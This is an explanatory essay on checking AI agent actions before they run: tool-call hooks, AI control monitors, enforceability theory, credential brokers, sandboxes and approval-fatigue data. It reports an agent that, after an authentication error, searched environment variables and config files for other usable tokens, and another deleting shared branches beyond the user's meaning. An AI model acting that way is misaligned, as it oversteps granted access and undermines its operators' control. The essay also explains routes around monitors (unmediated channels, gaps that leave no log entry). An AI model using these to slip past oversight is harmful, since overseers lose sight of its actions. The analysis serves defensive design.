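# Checking AI actions before they run, and what is lost when they cannot be intercepted

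## How an AI agent's actions can be paused and checked before they run

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and moving money. The model produces only text, which another program must turn into an action. Before that program acts, a person or a separate program can inspect the proposed action and refuse it. A pre-execution check is any inspection that must finish before an action takes effect.

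Such checks work only on interceptable actions, those that a separate component can hold, inspect and refuse before they take effect. A terminal command is interceptable. It is much less clear that motor commands sent fifty times a second are, or that a trained neural network delivered as a single finished file is in any useful sense. Each of these is an action channel, a route by which an AI system's output changes something outside the system. The checking habits that developers now take for granted formed around only one such channel, the tool call.

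### One tool call, step by step

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes tool use in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, which contains a tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text data format. The application runs code with those arguments. It then sends the result back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more calls. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model's reply contains the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris", but the weather isn't looked up until the developer's code runs.

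The scaffold, which is the software around the model, parses the model's reply, finds the matching function and runs it. It doesn't have to run the function immediately. If a reply contains several calls, the scaffold can handle them one at a time.

An agent's action should be checked after its tool call has been parsed but before it runs, when the arguments are complete and no files have been deleted. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, calls this point PreToolUse and gives an example. The model proposes the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Before running the command, Claude Code compares the tool's name with one pattern and the command with a narrower one. Both match, so it passes the full command to a short script that the user has installed. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a decision to deny. Claude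 Code then blocks the call and gives the model the reason, and the model continues working.

A script in this position can also allow the call, ask the user to decide or defer it, and it can rewrite the arguments. If several scripts disagree, a denial overrides any other decision. If a script returns nothing, the call is still subject to the usual permission rules. On most events the script has a default time limit of 600 seconds, so a deletion can wait ten minutes for a decision, which does little harm if the target is a build directory.

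*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists hooks in Cursor, LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw that can also block a tool call before it runs. Uchibeke works for a company with an authorisation product to promote, but the list covers software made by others. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes another framework, in which a hook before execution can approve, reject or modify a call, while a hook after execution can only shorten, summarise or reformat the tool's output.

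### What can fill the gap

A monitor is the component that observes an agent's actions and may be able to block or change them. It can be very simple. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested one that checks whether a shell command's syntax parses, whether the program exists, and whether the program accepts the given options. On a benchmark of 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, taking a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. It cannot judge whether a valid command is a good idea, and Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes rather than one that intends harm.

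Uchibeke's monitor compares each call with a written policy, such as a cap on payments, and takes a median of 53 milliseconds. For questions of judgement, developers tend to use a second language model. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed call and the tool's specification, but not the first model's reasoning. If the checker crashes or times out, the call does not run. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a more selective design, which checks calls that write data and lets most other proposals through. Ordinary code checks whatever can be settled from the tool records, a language model answers questions that depend on the conversation, and the agent must make a new proposal after an objection.

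*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes AI control as a field that studies monitoring systems under the worst-case assumption that the AI is misaligned. Researchers in this field have named two ways to check actions before they run. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developers trust scores each action that a stronger, untrusted model proposes. In trusted editing, the trusted model revises the proposed action before anything runs.

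### Five conditions

All these designs depend on the same five conditions. Few people list them because a coding agent in a terminal meets them so often.

1. Actions come in separate units.
2. Each action can wait for a verdict.
3. There are few enough actions to inspect.
4. The reviewer can tell what an action will do.
5. No action takes another route.

The format of a tool call marks where the action begins and ends, but continuous robot control has no such format. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot commands. At every time step, many of these models output a new list of numbers that sets joint torques or the velocity of the robot's hand. Knocking over a cup takes a sequence of these lists, and by the time a reviewer has seen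 enough of the sequence to recognise the action, the cup may already be falling.

Delaying a deletion does no harm, but delaying an emergency stop can do serious harm. Li and colleagues point out that when a situation plays out in milliseconds, a correct intervention may do no good if it comes late, and a slow check can even cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Pausing an action to check it therefore works only when the delay doesn't defeat the action's purpose.

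The number of actions matters because reviewers can examine only a limited number of actions or outputs in a given time, which is their review budget. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which Claude Code asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and acknowledges that people shown too many prompts stop looking at them closely. This is consistent with the usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% combines two different choices, and Anthropic published both numbers in support of a new default, under which a classifier reviews calls in the person's place on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Still, the numbers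 record what users did, which is better evidence on this point than what users say about their own diligence. A classifier enlarges the review budget, but very large outputs, such as a whole codebase delivered in an afternoon, can still exhaust it.

Whether a reviewer can tell what an action will do depends partly on how the agent writes it down. Althoubi ran a second experiment, on 640 edits to 224 Python files, comparing edits that quote the code they replace with edits that give line numbers. When the code had shifted by a single line, the line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of files and raised no error. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never changed the wrong place. If the quotation no longer matched, the edit failed and the agent received a message saying so. A reviewer who reads "replace lines 40 to 52" sees the entire action but can't tell which code it will remove. The hard case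 is an opaque artifact, such as a compiled program or a set of trained weights, because nobody can readily tell from its contents how it will later behave.

Claude Code has a harmless example of another route. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with the @ sign, the file's contents go to the model without a tool call, so a script that watches for file reads never runs. Anthropic documents this and provides a separate rule to cover it. Subprocesses, which are programs started by other programs, are more troublesome. Uchibeke cites guidance from the chip maker NVIDIA that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess. Uchibeke's own design also assumes that the scaffold calls the monitor faithfully, and it leaves attacks on the operating system's core to other defences. The condition fails altogether when an AI has access to infrastructure or hardware beneath the monitor.

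### What a failed condition costs

Checking an action before it runs can provide three benefits, and a system can lose one and keep the others. Prevention means the harmful action never takes effect. Timely detection means someone learns of the action in time to stop or reverse the harm. Attribution means investigators can later establish which system did what, and on whose authority.

Claude Code separates prevention from detection. Besides PreToolUse, it has an event called FileChanged, which fires when a watched file changes on disk, whatever program wrote to it. It can therefore detect changes that a check on tool calls would miss. But it fires after the change, so a script it triggers cannot block the write. For that script, the change is an observable-only action, one that a monitor can see but cannot prevent. Security theorists have worked out which rules a monitor can still enforce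 when some actions are observable-only.

Detection can fail even when the monitor checked the action in advance and allowed it. In Althoubi's experiment, for example, the agent received a report of success when edits were misplaced, and a later test can reveal the damage only if it happens to cover the affected lines.

Attributing an action to an agent depends more on records than on the power to block the action. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists logging every tool call as a use of hooks separate from blocking. Uchibeke's design records each decision in a signed, dated entry that lists the agent, the tool and the parameters. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) likens shared logs for high-stakes agents to aircraft flight recorders. The comparison fits because both record what happened without preventing it.

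The five conditions differ in what their failure takes away:

| Condition that fails | Prevention | Timely detection | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | Lost for single commands; operators can still stop the whole machine | Possible if harm builds up slowly | Survives if the machine logs its commands |
| Ability to wait | Lost, unless operators give up the purpose of the action | Useful only where they can still limit or reverse the effect | Survives |
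| Few enough to inspect | Lost for whatever nobody reads | Late, or by sampling | Survives; a log can be complete and unread |
| Predictable effects | Weak: reviewers can refuse but have no grounds to | Often only when the effects appear | Partial: the log shows who delivered the artifact, not what was in it |
| No other route | Lost | Lost, unless a separate sensor picks up the effect | Lost, if the checkpoint also keeps the log |

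The bottom row is the worst because the same component often both blocks actions and records them. In Uchibeke's design, the monitor writes a log entry when the scaffold calls it. An action that never reaches the monitor leaves no entry, and an investigator who reads the log later will see no sign that anything is missing.

### A deleted file and a moving arm

In the earlier example, an agent proposes to delete `/tmp/build`. The scaffold can pause the call before it runs, so the directory stays unchanged during the review. The reviewer sees one line of text with the program, the option and the path, and can list the directory's contents before deciding. If the reviewer refuses, the command doesn't run and nothing is deleted.

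A robot arm controlled by a VLA might be told to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. At 50 commands a second, the control period (the time between successive commands) is 20 milliseconds. A reviewer who could stop time at one of these commands would see a short row of numbers, perhaps one for each joint. Their effect depends on where the arm is, how fast it is moving and what is next to it. Unlike in the file example, withholding the command is not neutral, because the arm has momentum and may be holding something, and keeping still is itself an instruction that the motors have to carry out.

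Some things can be paused here too, but they are larger than a single command or come before it. An operator can hold the instruction before the arm moves, when the goal can be read but the path does not yet exist. Some VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands generated in one step, which gives a checker a bounded sequence to examine. Someone can also halt the entire machine. In the layered defences that Li and colleagues describe, a model that reasons about the meaning of a scene makes about one judgement a second, while a filter corrects commands about a hundred times a second.

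The command to delete a file exists in full and can be read before it runs, but a robot arm's movement mostly does not exist in that form beforehand. Both actions can be irreversible, since deleting a file without a backup can be as final as a collision.

People who accept that some actions fail these conditions disagree about what to do next. Security engineers who follow the reference monitor model, in which every access to a protected resource must pass through one component, would keep every consequential action behind a checkpoint and close any channel that lacks one. Many control engineers would replace approval with a fast automatic filter that corrects commands as fast as the machine issues them. Advocates of formal verification would check the whole program or controller before it runs. Engineers who plan for failure would let actions proceed without approval, provided that hard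 limits cap the damage and operators can recover from it. Others hold that where nobody can check what a system does, its developers must not deploy it unless they have good independent grounds to trust it.

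## What a monitor can enforce when it can block some actions and only observe others

When a system can take actions that a monitor cannot intercept, there are some rules that no monitor can enforce. Computer scientists have proved which rules these are, mostly with operating systems and access control in mind. They model a run of a system as a sequence of actions, called a trace, such as "read a file, write a file, send a message". A trace may end or go on forever, and a rule is a set of permitted traces.

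*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sets out the usual test of whether a monitor enforces a rule. The monitor must be sound, meaning that every run it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the program was going to obey the rule anyway. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by never letting the program start.

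### Halting the program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor with a single power. It observes each step that a program is about to take and halts the program if that step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later. Schneider proved that any rule such a monitor enforces must be a safety property, meaning a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. Every trace that breaks a safety property does so at some finite point, and nothing that comes afterwards can put it right. If P is the set of permitted traces, then in symbols:

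∀σ ∉ P, ∃ finite σ′ ≤ σ, ∀τ ≥ σ′ : τ ∉ P

Here σ′ ≤ σ means that σ′ is a beginning of σ, and τ ≥ σ′ means that τ starts with σ′.

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. No finite trace can rule it out, because the good thing might still come:

∀ finite σ, ∃τ ≥ σ : τ ∈ P

"Never delete the backups" is a safety property, and "test every backup eventually" is a liveness property. A monitor cannot enforce the second by halting the program, because the program might still run the test later, and halting it guarantees that it won't. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

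Schneider also gives the example of a rule that bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and the first read moves it to "file read", where it stays. That second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one.

Later authors often summarise the theorem as saying that a halting monitor enforces exactly the safety properties. That is right if the monitor can block every action (and can compute whether each one breaks the rule), but Schneider pointed out an exception, the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a wait that has run over can't be undone. But seconds pass whether or not the program is running, so halting it doesn't prevent the violation. If the rule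 counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because a halted program takes no steps, but this doesn't get the resource to the person waiting any sooner.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes more powerful monitors, which can halt a program, suppress some of its actions while it continues, or insert actions of their own. They can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

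Some monitors enforce rules by holding actions back. Suppose every payment must be followed by a delivery. The monitor withholds the payment while the program carries on as though it had paid, and releases both only when the program makes the delivery. This technique works for rules under which a permitted run keeps returning to points where everything done so far obeys the rule. Formally, every permitted infinite trace has infinitely many permitted beginnings, and every forbidden one has only finitely many. Ligatti and his colleagues call these rules infinite renewal properties.

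They also stated a caveat, which Khoury and Hallé quote at length. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses it, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. The reply comes from someone outside the monitor's control, who must receive the email before replying. In other cases, the monitor cannot insert an action because it lacks the secret key the action requires.

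Holding back a tool call for review, as in the coding agents described earlier, is simpler. The agent waits too, so the monitor doesn't have to simulate anything. In these models it counts as ordinary blocking with a slow check.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) also object that it remains unclear how an edit automaton would interact with a real system. They note that a later design by Ligatti and Reddy specifies that interface, but their main objection is that all of this work, including Schneider's, assumes that the monitor can control every action.

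### Actions that a monitor can see but not stop

Basin and colleagues divide a system's actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, and observable-only ones, which it can't. A clock tick is observable-only. An administrator's decision to give someone new permissions is also observable-only for most parts of a computer system.

They compare two rules about time. The first is a lockout, which forbids logins for three units of time after a failed login. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by counting ticks after the failure and blocking every login until the time is up. The second rule requires a delivery within three units of every request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the rule is not yet broken, but the next tick breaks it, and the monitor cannot block a tick. A rule that a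 robot must stop within 200 milliseconds of a person stepping in front of it has the same form. A monitor that can only block commands cannot enforce this rule, because it would have to issue the stop command itself.

Both rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense, so Basin and colleagues tighten the definition to separate them. Under their definition, every run that breaks the rule must pass a point of no return, and the monitor must be able to block the action at that point. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets this condition, a computer can always decide whether a finite history still complies with the rule, and the rule permits the empty history.

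Engineers can also check whether a rule is enforceable before they build anything. If a finite-state machine can express the rule, an algorithm can do this check and construct the monitor, though the computation may be very demanding for large machines. Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine enforceability for every rule that needs an unbounded stack of memory.

Khoury and Hallé refine the division further by treating blocking and inserting as separate powers. The result is four classes of action:

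| Class | Can the monitor add it? | Can the monitor block it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Insertable | Yes | No | An extra delay before a request |
| Suppressible | No | Yes | Sending an email |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

Earlier models are special cases in which every action belongs to the same class, suppressible for Schneider's monitor and controllable for edit automata. The classes also make the email caveat precise. To hold an action back and release it later, a monitor must be able to both block and insert it. An email is only suppressible, so the monitor can block it but cannot send it later on the program's behalf.

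A monitor that can insert actions but cannot block any can still make sure that a program closes every file it opens, by adding any missing close at the end. This works for rules under which a finite number of corrective steps can repair any violation. No corrective steps can repair the violation once a message has given a password to a stranger.

Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more power over any action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. If the monitor can only observe actions, it can enforce only rules that nobody could break.

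### The same condition in control engineering

Control engineers studied this problem decades earlier. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) studies a supervisor that watches a system generate events and can disable only some of them. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives examples ranging from computer operating systems to complex industrial processes. Lima's lecture slides, *Supervisory Control* (2002), list faults and the limits of hardware and actuators among the uncontrollable events in such systems.

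Their central condition is called controllability: no uncontrollable event may lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one. Let K be the set of permitted histories, L the set of all histories the system can produce, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. Then the condition is:

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event extends a permitted history and the system can produce the result, the extended history must also be permitted. The proof by Basin and colleagues contains an inclusion of the same form, with observable-only actions in place of uncontrollable events.

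When a rule fails the condition, Ramadge and Wonham look for the largest controllable set of histories inside the permitted one. This set is the least restrictive rule that a supervisor can enforce. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* shows how to compute it for rules that a finite-state machine can express. In outline, the procedure starts with all the permitted histories, discards those from which an uncontrollable event could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing is left to discard.

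### Never send after reading a secret

A coding agent can read a file of passwords and send messages over the network, but it must never send anything after reading the file. How much a monitor must restrict the agent to enforce this rule depends on which of the two actions the monitor can block.

**The monitor can block sending.** It lets the agent read the file and refuses any later send. The agent can still do everything else, including editing code and running tests. The monitor stops only runs that the rule forbids, so it is both sound and transparent. It must see reads, though it doesn't need to block them. If a read could happen unseen, the monitor would have to refuse every send.

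**The monitor can block only reading.** Suppose the agent has read the file and sent nothing. The rule permits this history, but the agent might send a message next, and the monitor couldn't stop it. The procedure therefore discards every history that contains a read. Sends are harmless in the remaining histories because the agent has no passwords to reveal, so the procedure stops there, and the rule has become "never read the file". The monitor is sound but no longer transparent, because it also prevents all the runs in which the agent would have used a password for its work and sent nothing afterwards. Halting the agent immediately after each read wouldn't solve this, because a monitor that could reliably do that before the next send could in effect block sends.

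**The monitor can block neither reads nor sends.** The procedure discards the histories that contain a read, as before. It must now also discard those without one, because the monitor could not stop a read followed by a send. That includes the empty history, so no supervisor can make this system obey the rule. The operators must either not start it or change what it can do.

Changing what the agent can do works because the condition depends on L, the set of histories the system can produce. If the operators unplug the network cable, no history in L contains a send, so the agent can safely read anything. Khoury and Hallé likewise show how to account for a monitor that has a reliable model of what the program can do.

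How much the agent loses also depends on how close to the harm the monitor can still act. Suppose the monitor cannot block a send, but the agent must first open a connection, which the monitor can block and which stays open afterwards. Reading the file is then safe if no connection is open, and opening a connection is safe if the agent has not read the file. The monitor allows whichever comes first and blocks the other. The agent loses more than it would if the monitor could block sends, because it cannot read the file with a connection open even if it would have sent nothing afterwards, but it can still read the file if it has not opened a connection.

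In general, when a monitor cannot block a late action, it has to refuse the last blockable action that makes the harm possible. This also stops every harmless run that would have included that action. The earlier the action comes, the more harmless runs the monitor usually stops, because the agent has revealed less of what it intends to do. Schneider had already observed that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces a looser one, but forbids some behavior the looser rule allows, and that the strictest rule permits nothing.

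### Safeguards for AI agents

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents. Its running example is an agent helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies to the draft as it was before her edit.

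Their safeguard checks each action the agent proposes. Among other things, the evidence must be current, the agent must have the authority to act, and the proposed change must be allowed. The safeguard can block the agent's actions, but it cannot control Oma's edits or other changes in the outside world.

Alglave and Cousot prove that if a run breaks the policy, the violation first appears at a step that the system controls, so the safeguard always has a chance to refuse it. They identify this as the controllability condition from execution monitoring. Their policy meets the condition by construction because it restricts only the agent's own actions, so nothing that Oma does can violate it. They are clear that the policy does not guarantee anything about the state of the world. Their safeguard can enforce the rule "The agent never marks a draft ready on outdated evidence", but it cannot enforce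 "The application is always correct", because Oma can break that rule with a single edit, leaving no agent action to refuse. To guarantee a rule of that kind, developers would also have to show that no uncontrolled step can break it.

Their results on observation are more informative. Suppose Oma edits the form before the readiness check and nothing records the edit. The service that performs the check returns the same reading for the old draft and the new one, so a guard that relies on it must treat them alike. If the guard accepts both, it will sometimes approve the wrong draft, and if it rejects both, it will refuse legitimate requests. More computation over the same records cannot distinguish the drafts, but adding a second service that reports edits would let the guard do so.

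Alglave and Cousot derive from this the most permissive guard that is still sound. It accepts an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that matches its observations. Poor observation therefore has much the same effect as poor control, because the guard must refuse harmless actions to be sure of refusing the harmful ones. The same is true of a gateway between an agent and its tools. If the gateway doesn't receive the information that separates a good request from a bad one, no policy will let it tell them apart.

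They verified a complete small instance of the passport example by machine and built a software library that they use for three applications. This is good evidence that the definitions are consistent and that programmers can implement them, but it is no evidence of how often a deployed agent's safeguard gets the observations it needs. The proofs also take as given the domain knowledge and policy supplied by whoever builds the application.

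### Where the assumptions give way

All these theorems assume that the monitor receives a correct and complete account of what the system does. Schneider acknowledges that this is a demanding assumption in the case of reading and sending. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and whoever writes the rule must identify them all, because the monitor won't apply the rule to any they miss. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor or its record of past events.

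The rule "never send after reading" is presumably meant to keep the passwords private, but no rule about single runs can express exactly that. Whether a message reveals a password depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that actually happens. Schneider concludes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce something stricter. So even when the monitor can block every send, the rule also stops the agent from sending a harmless status report after reading the passwords.

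The models also represent behavior as separate events. Basin and colleagues defend this by noting that real clocks have limited precision and that a monitor checks a system only at particular moments. This is reasonable for software, and a monitor can also treat each of a robot's motor commands as an event. But Schneider's monitor works because a halted program produces no further events, whereas a moving arm has momentum and can keep moving after the program halts. The model then has to treat physical motion as uncontrollable. Control engineers have a continuous counterpart of the theory for this, based on sets of states that a controller can keep the machine from leaving.

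For AI systems, decidability is the hardest assumption to meet. A monitor can easily decide whether an action is a send, but it is much harder to decide whether a program the agent has written is harmful, and no procedure can do this for every program. The definition used by Basin and colleagues requires the monitor to reach an answer eventually but sets no time limit, so a rule can count as enforceable even if the check takes an hour and the action can wait only a second.

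The theory treats all possible runs alike, however often they occur, so its negative results can look worse than they are. When it classes a rule as unenforceable, a monitor cannot guarantee the rule, but violations may still be rare. Basin and colleagues point out that detecting and reporting violations is easier than preventing them. For example, a monitor that cannot block a send can still report that the send followed a read.

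## The view that every action should be kept behind a checkpoint

Proofs about monitors assume a fixed set of actions that a monitor can block, but engineers decide much of that set when they build a system. For example, whoever gives an agent a mail account and a network connection could instead route its email through a program that inspects it first. Security engineers who hold the checkpoint view therefore treat an unblockable action as a design fault that the builders should correct, even if the system becomes slower or less capable.

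### The reference monitor

Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Locks and guards could not stop a hostile user who had a valid login. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This component checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

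Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. First, it must be tamperproof. Second, the system must always invoke it, and any program exempt from its checks becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards. Third, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed this test. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write data on a device, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

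Anderson thought engineers had little chance of securing such a system afterwards, but he saw a limited use for existing machines in running a database service whose users could only submit queries. Developers of AI agents have a similar choice. They can give an agent a terminal that runs any program or ten narrowly defined tools, whose use is much easier to check.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which are central to the checkpoint view. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The reason for refusing by default is that mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty rule for granting access tends to block a legitimate user, which someone soon notices,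 while a faulty rule for denying access tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### A broker that holds the keys

A credential broker applies these principles to an agent's dealings with outside services. The broker, not the agent, holds the passwords and access tokens. To act, the agent sends the broker a request. The broker checks the request against its rules and, if they allow it, attaches the credential, makes the call and returns the result. It refuses any request it does not recognise.

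*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers separated credentials from an agent. In their first design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the access tokens. Limiting what each token allowed would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with it, so they put the tokens for external tools in a vault outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the code runs. A proxy fetches the right token and makes the call, and not even the scaffold sees the token.

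A proxy can also check what the agent is asking for. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Git, the version-control system that programmers use to share code. The agent has a limited credential that identifies it to the proxy. When the agent tries to upload changes, the proxy attaches the real token only after checking, among other things, that the changes are going to the configured branch. Ordinary software can work with such a proxy too. In the sandboxes that Docker's *Credentials* describes, a program that looks for a secret key finds a placeholder, and the proxy supplies the real key in outgoing requests.

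In an incident at Anthropic, an agent hit an authentication error and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use. If it had been running behind a broker, it would have found none that worked.

Keeping the key secret is not enough, however. If a proxy attaches the key to every request for a given service, the agent cannot steal the key but can still delete every record in the account. Onyx, a software vendor, claims that an agent cannot misuse credentials it does not possess. The agent cannot copy them elsewhere, but it can misuse the account through any request the proxy forwards. Preventing this requires a rule about requests. Onyx's own design includes one, which determines whether to allow a request, ask about it or deny it.

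Defaults also matter. *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, a test of Anthropic's service by the firm Pluto Security, praises the vault but notes that the sandbox has unrestricted outbound internet access unless the customer limits it. Saltzer and Schroeder would have blocked that access unless the customer allowed it.

A broker controls only actions that need a credential. Deleting a local file usually needs none, so the operating system has to restrict it. The arrangement also assumes that the agent has no access to the systems the broker runs on.

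### Making a stopping point where none exists

Some tasks have no natural point where a reviewer can inspect a complete action. Engineers can often create one, but the reviewer then sees less of what the system does.

One option is to approve a plan instead of each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, although a user may reject one because they prefer another design. However, someone who approves a plan doesn't see the individual commands. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. A plan with the same wording would have been just as ambiguous. Plan approval also needs something that compares each later action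 with the plan, or the agent can depart from it without anyone knowing.

Another option is to approve a region and let the system act freely inside it. In the sandbox from *Beyond permission prompts*, the user chooses which directories and network hosts the agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, even on programs the agent's commands start. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. But the approver no longer sees what happens inside the boundary, where the agent could overwrite a week of work or send private files to an approved host. For a robot, the region might be a volume of space with a speed limit. The approver would not see the arm's path or know whether it was carrying a sponge or a knife.

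Rehearsing actions in a copy of the system moves the checkpoint to the end of the work. At Nuro, a customer that Anthropic cites, agents run overnight and return pull requests (proposed code changes) for engineers to review in the morning. The engineers see the finished changes but not the steps that produced them. The copy also doesn't show how the real system has changed in the meantime, so a database update that worked on last night's copy may fail on today's data. Some actions, such as sending an email, can hardly be rehearsed because the copy doesn't include the recipient.

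Capping the rate of action gives reviewers time to inspect each item, but it also rewards an agent for putting more into each action. If the cap is ten actions an hour, a thousand-line script may count as one of them. The approver then doesn't see the intermediate results, which might have been a reason to stop halfway. Anthropic's classifier evaluates a whole chain of shell commands as one action, which is sensible for a machine but harder for a tired person. If the queue is long, the approver may also be judging a request that made sense an hour ago but no longer does.

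Finally, the approver can refuse compiled programs, demand the source code and build the program from it. But reading the source code does not reveal what the compiler did with it. Anderson recognised this problem and wanted engineers either to certify that compilers contained no hidden entry points or to check their output independently. Trained weights have no source code in this sense, because the training program and data do not spell out what the finished network will do.

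### How people handle permission prompts

A checkpoint that relies on a person's approval works only if that person can and does refuse bad requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates alone do not show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also accept most requests if most were harmless.

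A controlled experiment in the August report is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them it concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

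The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. But the testers' miss rate was above 80%, so real developers could do much better and still be poor reviewers.

Users also widen permissions to avoid prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, a share that was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad, for example allowing anything that runs through Python, which can do nearly everything a shell can. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of shortcut in 1975, advising designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. According to The Decoder's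 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on another Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

Developers responded by asking people less often and giving much of the remaining review to models. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as a preview in March, five months before the company announced it as a default. In this mode, fixed rules allow file reads and edits within the project, and the classifier judges riskier actions such as most shell commands. Claude Code ignores users' broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Similarly, when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs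 to act outside its sandbox, a second agent can decide in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

These changes are compatible with the checkpoint view, since Anderson's monitor was a mechanism rather than a person clicking a button. But they fit his third requirement badly, because nobody can analyse a language model completely and developers have to estimate its reliability from samples. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

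### Whether most actions need approval at all

Critics of this view argue that strict checkpoints defeat themselves because they slow the work, people start approving by habit, and organisations then loosen the rules. OpenAI, describing its automatic code reviewer, warns that users will bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome, and says it gave up some detection to reduce false alarms. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that the 93% acceptance rate shows that human approval is not working as a meaningful control. The lost time also matters commercially. Anthropic found that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, the mode's users completed about 25% more pull requests, though the keenest developers may have adopted it first.

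Defenders of checkpoints reply that complete mediation requires a check on every action but doesn't require a person to approve each one. Fixed rules can settle routine cases in milliseconds and leave a small minority for approval. OpenAI reports that on its internal Codex traffic, the automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, while 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If both figures describe the same traffic, only about 8% of actions needed review. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), an anonymous blog's account of an Anthropic study, reports that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At these rates, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about 80 reviews, or eight if only irreversible actions were reviewed.

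The second standard is too narrow. As with the password file, a harmless read may be the last step a monitor can block, so a sensible rule would also send some reversible actions for approval.

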